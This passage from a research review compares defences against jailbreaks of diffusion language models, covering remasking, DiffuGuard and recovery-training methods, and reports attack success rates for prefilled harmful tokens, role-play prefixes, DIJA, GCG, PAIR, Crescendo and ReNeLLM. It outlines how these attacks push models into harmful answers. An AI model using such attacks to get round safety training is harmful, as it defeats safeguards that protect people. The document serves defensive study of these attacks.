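After the model writes its first block of 32 tokens, a classifier with about 4,000 parameters uses the model's activations to estimate how likely the answer is to be unsafe. Unlike DiffuGuard's audit, the classifier examines what the model has written. If the estimate is too high, the sampler blanks the whole block and 80% of the prompt's tokens, and the model fills both in again with steering applied.

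The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over three attacks: DIJA, the prefix attack (role-play text added to the request), and PAP (persuasive rewording).

| Model | Requests | No defence | Safety reminder | DiffuGuard | Steering and remasking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | JailbreakBench | 41.4 | 50.7 | 33.5 | 22.7 |
| LLaDA | HarmBench | 50.4 | 50.5 | 39.4 | 24.9 |
| LLaDA | StrongREJECT | 47.5 | 50.2 | 40.8 | 25.6 |
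| Dream | JailbreakBench | 18.5 | 15.8 | 42.2 | 17.3 |
| Dream | HarmBench | 21.3 | 14.7 | 43.4 | 19.3 |
| Dream | StrongREJECT | 21.0 | 17.4 | 38.0 | 18.5 |

The method roughly halved LLaDA's unsafe rate but barely changed Dream's; the simple reminder was more effective on Dream. The method's success also depended on the attack. On JailbreakBench, it cut LLaDA's unsafe rate from 32.7% to 0.7% under the prefix attack, but only from 85.5% to 63.4% under DIJA.

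An ablation under DIJA suggests that most of the gain depended on erasing the request rather than reopening the answer. LLaDA's unsafe rate was 73.5% without steering and 82.0% when the prompt was left intact. Blanking and steering the first block with the request still in place lowered the rate by only 3.5 points.

Lee and colleagues argue that erasing part of the prompt disrupts attacks but not harmless requests. When they raised the erased share from 60% to 100% in Dream, the unsafe rate under DIJA fell from 77.9% to 26.5%, and needless refusals on XSTest rose only from 13.2% to 17.0%. But erasure happens only when the classifier reports danger, which should be rare for harmless requests, so the small increase doesn't show that those requests withstand erasure. Once most of the request is gone, the model may answer a different question, which one of the two judges was instructed to count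 as a refusal.

Needless refusals did not rise much. On XSTest, LLaDA refused 13.8% of the harmless prompts, up from 11.5%, and Dream refused 23.7%, down from 32.9%. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.5% to 73.0% for LLaDA and from 33.9% to 31.7% for Dream, while scores on MATH-500 hardly changed. Running the classifier after every block instead of only the first lowered LLaDA's unsafe rate under DIJA from 59.3% to 52.6%, according to one judge, but raised the extra computation from about 20% to 39%.

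### Opposite results for DiffuGuard

The two studies report opposite results for DiffuGuard on Dream. Lee and colleagues found that it raised the average unsafe rate on JailbreakBench from 18.5% to 42.2%. Li and colleagues reported a fall from 34.85% to 7.57% across their six attacks, and from 7.33% to 5.00% on jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench.

Lee and colleagues counted an answer as broken if it was empty, kept repeating tokens, or contained tokens that were neither English nor numbers. Each pair below, taken from their detailed results, gives the percentage of broken answers for Dream on JailbreakBench without and with DiffuGuard.

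| Attack | Unsafe, Llama Guard 4 | Unsafe, gpt-oss | Broken answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 0.0 / 28.7 | 0.0 / 42.0 | 0.0 / 89.0 |
| PAP | 8.3 / 24.3 | 31.3 / 45.0 | 7.0 / 96.7 |
| DIJA | 64.3 / 60.0 | 7.3 / 53.3 | 2.5 / 90.5 |

About nine in ten of the answers with DiffuGuard were broken, so the two studies may largely disagree about how to score damaged text. Li and colleagues used a judge instructed to count filler as safe. The gpt-oss judge's rubric starts with a check for whether the model refused, and garbled text contains no refusal. This difference could explain the DIJA row, where only gpt-oss reported an increase, but it can't fully explain the prefix row, where both judges reported a large rise from zero. Some of that rise may be real, since any method that can reopen a commitment can also discard a good one.

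Differences in implementation probably matter too. Lee and colleagues found that DiffuGuard cut LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.5% to 12.7%, while Li and colleagues reported a drop of only three points. A gap that large suggests the two groups did not run the same procedure. Lee and colleagues state that they used the default configuration, but their paper refers to a table of settings that is missing. They also used 128 steps instead of 64, which changes how fast the noise fades and how the repair compares with normal generation.

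Their other baseline also looks unusual. In their tests, the safety reminder made LLaDA refuse 84.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, whereas *Beyond the Prompt* measured 20.56%. The reminders may be worded differently, but the gap is another reason not to treat their DiffuGuard figures as decisive.

The attacks also differed in how far a defence could lower the unsafe rate. Without a defence, Dream's unsafe rate under DIJA was far lower in the tests by Lee and colleagues, and its rate under the prefix attack was already zero, so a defence could not lower it.

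Both groups found that DiffuGuard reduced harm under DIJA for LLaDA, but by very different amounts. The rate fell from 98.65% to 51.92% in one study and from 85.5% to 76.5% in the other. For Dream, it is still unclear whether DiffuGuard reduces or increases harm. Settling this would take a test with the original code, in which people read the answers and count refusals, harmful answers and broken text separately.

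## Training models to recover from a bad start

Reopening removes a bad start from the text. Training can instead teach the model to continue safely from one, so the sampler needs no extra steps. The theory behind this comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns a task by copying an expert.

### How small errors add up

In 2010, Ross and Bagnell analysed the simplest form of imitation, in which the learner trains only on situations that the expert reached. After training, it picks a wrong action in those situations with probability ε. When it then works alone for *T* steps, its first mistake can put it in a situation the expert never reached. Its training guarantees nothing there, so in the worst case it gets every later step wrong too. Ross and Bagnell proved that the expected number of extra mistakes is at most *T*²ε.

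The table uses ε = 0.01 and compares two extremes. In the worst case, the expected number of wrong steps is *T* minus the sum of (1 − ε)^t for *t* from 1 to *T*.

| Steps | Mistakes have no effect on later steps | Every step after the first mistake is wrong | Bound *T*²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

Ten times as many steps produce ten times as many mistakes in the first case and about 70 times as many in the second.

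In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert marks the right action in every situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on these corrections together with its earlier data. After enough rounds, the expected number of extra mistakes over T steps is at most about *u*Tε, where ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches, and *u* is the most extra mistakes that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the bound is 3 mistakes if *u* is 3. If one wrong action can ruin every step after it, *u* is 100 and the bound is 100 mistakes.

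Linear growth therefore depends on the expert knowing the right action even after the learner has gone wrong, the learner being able to learn it, and mistakes being recoverable. The guarantee also covers only situations that the learner reaches by itself, which is a problem for safety because an attacker can put a model in situations it would almost never reach alone.

### Parsers that practise on their own mistakes

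Goldberg and Elhadad's easy-first parser learned only from partial trees without mistakes. Later parsers used a dynamic oracle, which gives the best remaining actions for any partial parse, including one that already contains errors. It can therefore serve as the expert in DAgger. Lê and Fokkens contrast it with the older static oracle, which gives one correct sequence of actions per sentence. The drawback of dynamic oracles is that researchers have to design a new one for each set of parsing rules.

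Lê and Fokkens used reinforcement learning instead. Their parser sampled eight parses of each training sentence, and the reward for a parse was its number of correct labelled arcs. Training made a parse more likely if its reward exceeded half the number of words in the sentence, and less likely otherwise. The reward scored the parse as a whole and did not show which actions were wrong.

The best version, which also kept the highest-scoring parses in memory, raised accuracy on the Penn Treebank from 91.3% to 92.2% and reduced decision errors from 5,177 to 4,476. Propagated errors fell by 26%, compared with 9% for all other errors. They account for 51.9% of the total reduction, and their share of all errors fell from 27.0% to 23.1%.

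A control version of the parser was trained with the new objective, but only on correct sequences of actions. Its accuracy rose to 91.8%, while the share of propagated errors fell only to 25.5%. Training on imperfect parses therefore accounted for less than half of the full accuracy gain but most of the reduction in error propagation.

Parsing suits this kind of training because each mistake does little direct damage. A decision error directly caused about 1.4 wrong arcs on average, both before and after the training.

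### Recovery examples

Ordinary safety training resembles the training of those early parsers, because hardly any of the refusals the model is trained on follow a bad opening. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Shallow alignment lowers the first probability but leaves the second high. If they are 0.001 and 0.95, for example, the model almost never starts the answer on its own, but it continues 95% of the time when someone else supplies the first token.

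In 2024, Qi and colleagues tried to lower the second factor with what they called safety recovery examples. They used 256 sets of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat saw the request and the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer, and learned to continue with the refusal, often in the middle of a sentence. Half of the time *k* was zero, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The training minimised

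0.2 × [−log P(refusal | request, first *k* harmful tokens)] + 0.8 × [−log P(original answer | harmless request)]

averaged over the data. The second term teaches the model to keep its old answers to ordinary requests.

| Test | Attack success before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
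| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Unusual sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Unusual sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The model had practised only on supplied openings. GCG and unusual sampling settings lead to a compliant opening in other ways, and the training also helped against both, though less reliably. On a general test of helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

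### Reinforcement learning from forced openings

The recovery examples supply both the bad start and the recovery from it, while *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) supplies only the bad start. Zhou and colleagues had found that their probe stopped detecting a request's harmfulness after a compliant opening. They wanted to preserve the harmfulness signal and use it as a reward.

They first train a small network, the intent probe, to read a model's activations. It learns to give the same reading for a harmful request alone, with a compliant opening, with a string of attack text, or with part of a harmful answer, and to give different readings for different requests. In the second stage, the model receives a harmful request with one of these additions and writes several continuations of its own. Each token adds a penalty of

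max(0, similarity − 0.2)

where the similarity is between the probe's current reading and its reading of the original request. The total penalty counts against a general score for the quality of the text, which discourages the model from simply writing nothing. If the similarity stays at 0.8 for 50 tokens, the penalty is 30. If the model turns to a refusal after five tokens and the similarity drops below 0.2, the penalty is 3. The model then learns to prefer the better-scoring continuations from the same start.

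The probe is meant to recognise a harmful request whatever text follows it, but the reward relies on the similarity falling when the model refuses. If the probe fully met that aim, the reward would penalise refusals too. The harmful training cases do not include refusals, so nothing in the probe's objective directly trains it to distinguish refusal from compliance.

The results are nevertheless strong. When the attacker supplied the opening, the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 51.24% to zero, and the rate against three other models also fell to zero. For ReNeLLM, an attack that hides the request inside another task, the rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 80.48% to 4.63%. CodeChameleon, which disguises the request in code, still succeeded about a quarter of the time against all four models.

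Zhou and colleagues ran their own comparison only for supplied openings. They took the other baselines from earlier papers, and attack success rates can differ widely between studies. After their training, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 18.62% under GCG on AdvBench, close to the 19.0% that Qi and colleagues had reached with 256 fixed examples. The setups may differ, but these results give little reason to think that the more elaborate training works better against GCG.

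The model remained much more vulnerable to GCG attacks when the probe's penalty was switched off, so the reward itself clearly mattered. Scores in mathematics, programming and truthfulness rose or fell by less than four points.

### Recovery Alignment in diffusion models

A bad start in a diffusion model can be a few words anywhere in the answer. In *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, Yamabe and Sakuma (2025) placed tokens from a harmful answer at random positions among LLaDA's 128 blanks and let the model fill in the rest. One token raised the attack success rate from 2.0% to 17.3%, four raised it to 44.0%, and sixteen raised it to 88.7%.

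A word can make a refusal less likely without being harmful itself. In a test with a single dangerous request, Yamabe and Sakuma inserted one word in the middle of the answer and measured the probability of a refusal phrase. Words that imply a continuing answer, such as "Finally", lowered it sharply. Even "mountain" lowered it, while words such as "weapon" had no consistent effect. Refusals often mention what is being refused, so a harmful word can fit into one, but "Finally" and "mountain" rarely do. A start is apparently bad when it is hard to fit into a refusal.

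The Recovery Alignment method takes a harmful answer from an existing dataset, keeps some of its tokens and blanks out the rest. The model completes the text, a reward model scores the result for safety and usefulness, and reinforcement learning trains the model to produce higher-scoring completions. The number of harmful tokens kept increases steadily over 2,500 training steps, so the model trains on easier cases first. When the hardest cases contained too many harmful tokens, the model learned to get reward by producing meaningless text.

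The most useful comparison is with a version trained the same way, except that it always started from blanks. The table gives attack success rates for LLaDA on JailbreakBench requests, with success judged by GPT-4o. Crescendo is an attack that escalates over several turns of conversation.

| Test | Original (%) | MOSA (%) | Trained from blanks (%) | Recovery Alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
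| 4 harmful tokens | 44.0 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| 16 harmful tokens | 88.7 | 79.7 | 76.7 | 8.3 |
| 32 harmful tokens | 96.7 | 94.7 | 92.3 | 50.7 |
| DIJA | 92.0 | 86.7 | 82.3 | 35.7 |
| PAIR | 44.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 | 10.0 |
| Crescendo | 81.3 | 66.3 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 92.7 | 77.7 | 75.7 | 72.3 |

When a response already began with sixteen harmful tokens, training on bad starts made the difference between 76.7% and 8.3%. This is the best evidence in the safety research that a model must be trained on bad starts to recover from them, as Young predicted from an analysis of reinforcement learning.

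Recovery becomes difficult at 32 tokens. A quarter of the answer is then permanently fixed, so the model has to write a safe text around the words of a harmful one. In the theory's terms, *u* has become large. Remasking might make the start recoverable again.

LLaDA's average over eleven general benchmarks was almost unchanged, at 52.6% compared with 52.2%. But its score fell from 22.0% to 17.1% on HumanEval, a programming test, and rose from 47.6% to 53.4% on TruthfulQA.

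### MOSA and the middle of the answer

The column for MOSA shows what happens when training targets particular positions but still starts from blanks. Xie and colleagues designed the method to target the middle of an answer because they believed it matters most for safety. Their experiment with inserted phrases is weak evidence for that view, but they also chose the middle because attackers find it hard to manipulate. An attack optimised to produce a chosen phrase succeeded 33% of the time at the first token and 2% at the thirtieth.

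MOSA tries a refusal sentence at every position between the 20th and 60th tokens and takes the highest log-probability. It does the same with a harmful sentence. The reward is the first value minus the second, and a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Each refusal sentence includes an end marker, so an answer should stop early even if it begins by complying. Training on 3,000 harmful questions took about 12 minutes on two GPUs.

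In Yamabe and Sakuma's tests, MOSA performed about as well as reinforcement learning that starts from a blank answer, and far worse than Recovery Alignment. The tests with harmful tokens already in the answer are somewhat unfair to MOSA, since Xie and colleagues assumed an attacker who can only send prompts. But PAIR and Crescendo use only prompts, and Recovery Alignment did better than MOSA against both.

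### Teaching the model to stop

A2D, the method of Jeung and colleagues, has a simpler aim because the model only has to stop, not write a refusal around the bad text.

The training data are 30,000 examples from BeaverTails, a collection of requests with safe and unsafe answers. The procedure blanks out a random share of every answer. The model learns to restore the missing words in safe answers, as in ordinary training, and to predict the end-of-text token at every blank in harmful ones. Because the number and position of the blanks vary, the model is trained to stop both early and late in generation, whatever order the sampler uses.

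On HarmBench requests, A2D lowered DIJA's success rate against LLaDA from 82.9% to 1.3%. Training on complete refusals to the same kind of request lowered it only to 79.6%. A2D still brought the success rate close to zero in a harder test, where all but one sentence of a harmful answer was already in place.

Jeung and colleagues also ran LLaDA with five commitment orders before and after the training, so the effects of changing the order and changing the model can be compared directly. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

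| Order | PAIR, original | PAIR, A2D | DIJA, original | DIJA, A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 71.3 | 22.5 | 81.3 | 1.3 |
| Right to left | 76.9 | 8.8 | 79.4 | 0.6 |
| Confidence | 76.3 | 12.5 | 83.1 | 1.3 |
| Entropy | 75.0 | 9.4 | 84.4 | 0.6 |
| Random | 73.1 | 18.1 | 76.9 | 1.3 |

In the original model, the best and worst orders under PAIR differed by less than six points. Training lowered the rate by 49 to 68 points, depending on the order. For this model and these attacks, training mattered much more than order.

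After the training, the order made more difference, and left-to-right generation was the least safe under PAIR. End markers may explain this. An end marker can lead to more of them in the positions before it, as in Yao's example, so a sampler that works from the right could fill a whole answer with them, and an empty answer counts as safe. Even without extra training, the original Dream model wrote little except end markers when it generated from right to left, so PAIR succeeded against it only 0.6% of the time.

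The defence also works with stop signals other than the end marker. When Jeung and colleagues used other tokens, including the word "the", DIJA still succeeded no more than 3.1% of the time. Those versions lost more general knowledge than the one using the end marker, probably because models have already learned that the end marker appears many times in a row.

When the model stops, it gives the user no explanation, and whatever it has already written remains. In one example, it wrote a sentence promising to help with smuggling and then ended. The signal to stop can appear early enough to avoid this. In LLaDA-1.5, the probability of an end marker at the first blank usually separated harmful from harmless requests in the first denoising step. Rejecting requests when this probability exceeded 0.9 made refusals six times faster, with a needless refusal rate of 1.6% on XSTest.

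A2D is the only one of these methods tested directly for over-refusal, and the results are good but not entirely clear. The trained models refused none of the XSTest prompts. *Beyond the Prompt* found that the unmodified LLaDA refused 12.22%, so either the training made LLaDA less cautious with harmless requests or the two studies scored refusals differently. On 70 long, harmless prompts from another collection, LLaDA's compliance fell from 55.7% to 47.1%, while LLaDA-1.5's rose from 45.7% to 54.3%. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics fell by at most about two points.

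### Whose mistakes the model practises on

In the theory, a learner improves by visiting its own mistakes. The safety methods follow this only in part:

| Method | Where the start comes from | Who writes the rest in training | What guides the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser of Lê and Fokkens | The parser itself | The parser | Number of correct arcs |
| Recovery examples | A prepared harmful answer | The training data | A fixed refusal |
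| Forced openings | Prepared attack text or a harmful answer | The model | Intent probe and quality score |
| Recovery Alignment | A prepared harmful answer | The model | Reward model |
| MOSA | Blanks | Nobody | Probability of set phrases |
| A2D | A prepared harmful answer | The training data | End markers |

The version of Recovery Alignment that started from blanks matches the parser most closely, since the model itself produced every state it trained on. It was also far less robust than the version with prepared starts. This is consistent with the theory, which only guarantees average performance over the situations that the learner reaches by itself. If a model reaches a certain bad start once in 1,000 answers and fails every time, its overall error rate rises by only 0.001, but an attacker who can force that start will succeed every time.

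Many of a language model's bad starts are chosen by someone else, whereas a parser reaches its bad starts by accident. Training on prepared starts is therefore reasonable, but it departs from the theory, so the theory's guarantee no longer applies. Whether the training helps depends on how closely the prepared starts resemble the ones the model will encounter.

The gains carry over well to new kinds of bad start that also contain visible signs of a harmful answer. Recovery Alignment trained on scattered tokens but still cut the success rate of DIJA, an attack that supplies a written outline, from 92.0% to 35.7%. A2D did better against the same attack in its own study, perhaps because an end marker fits into outlines where a coherent safe reply would not. The two studies used different requests and answer lengths, so a fair comparison would require testing both methods under the same conditions.

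Results are less consistent for disguised requests. With GPT-4o as the judge, practice on bad starts barely helped LLaDA against ReNeLLM on JailbreakBench, where attacks succeeded 72.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% after training from blanks. With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, the rates for the same two versions were 45.0% and 68.3%. On 50 AdvBench requests, again judged by GPT-4o, the practice lowered the success rate from 96% to 56%. It did not help MMaDA, a weaker model, on JailbreakBench when GPT-4o was the judge.

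Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that the training fails when the wording of the answer doesn't show the harm. A model must detect that a text is harmful before it can use what it has learned about turning back. The confidence shortcut leads to a similar prediction about requests that look harmless. Neither a better order of decisions nor practice in recovery enables the model to detect this kind of harm.
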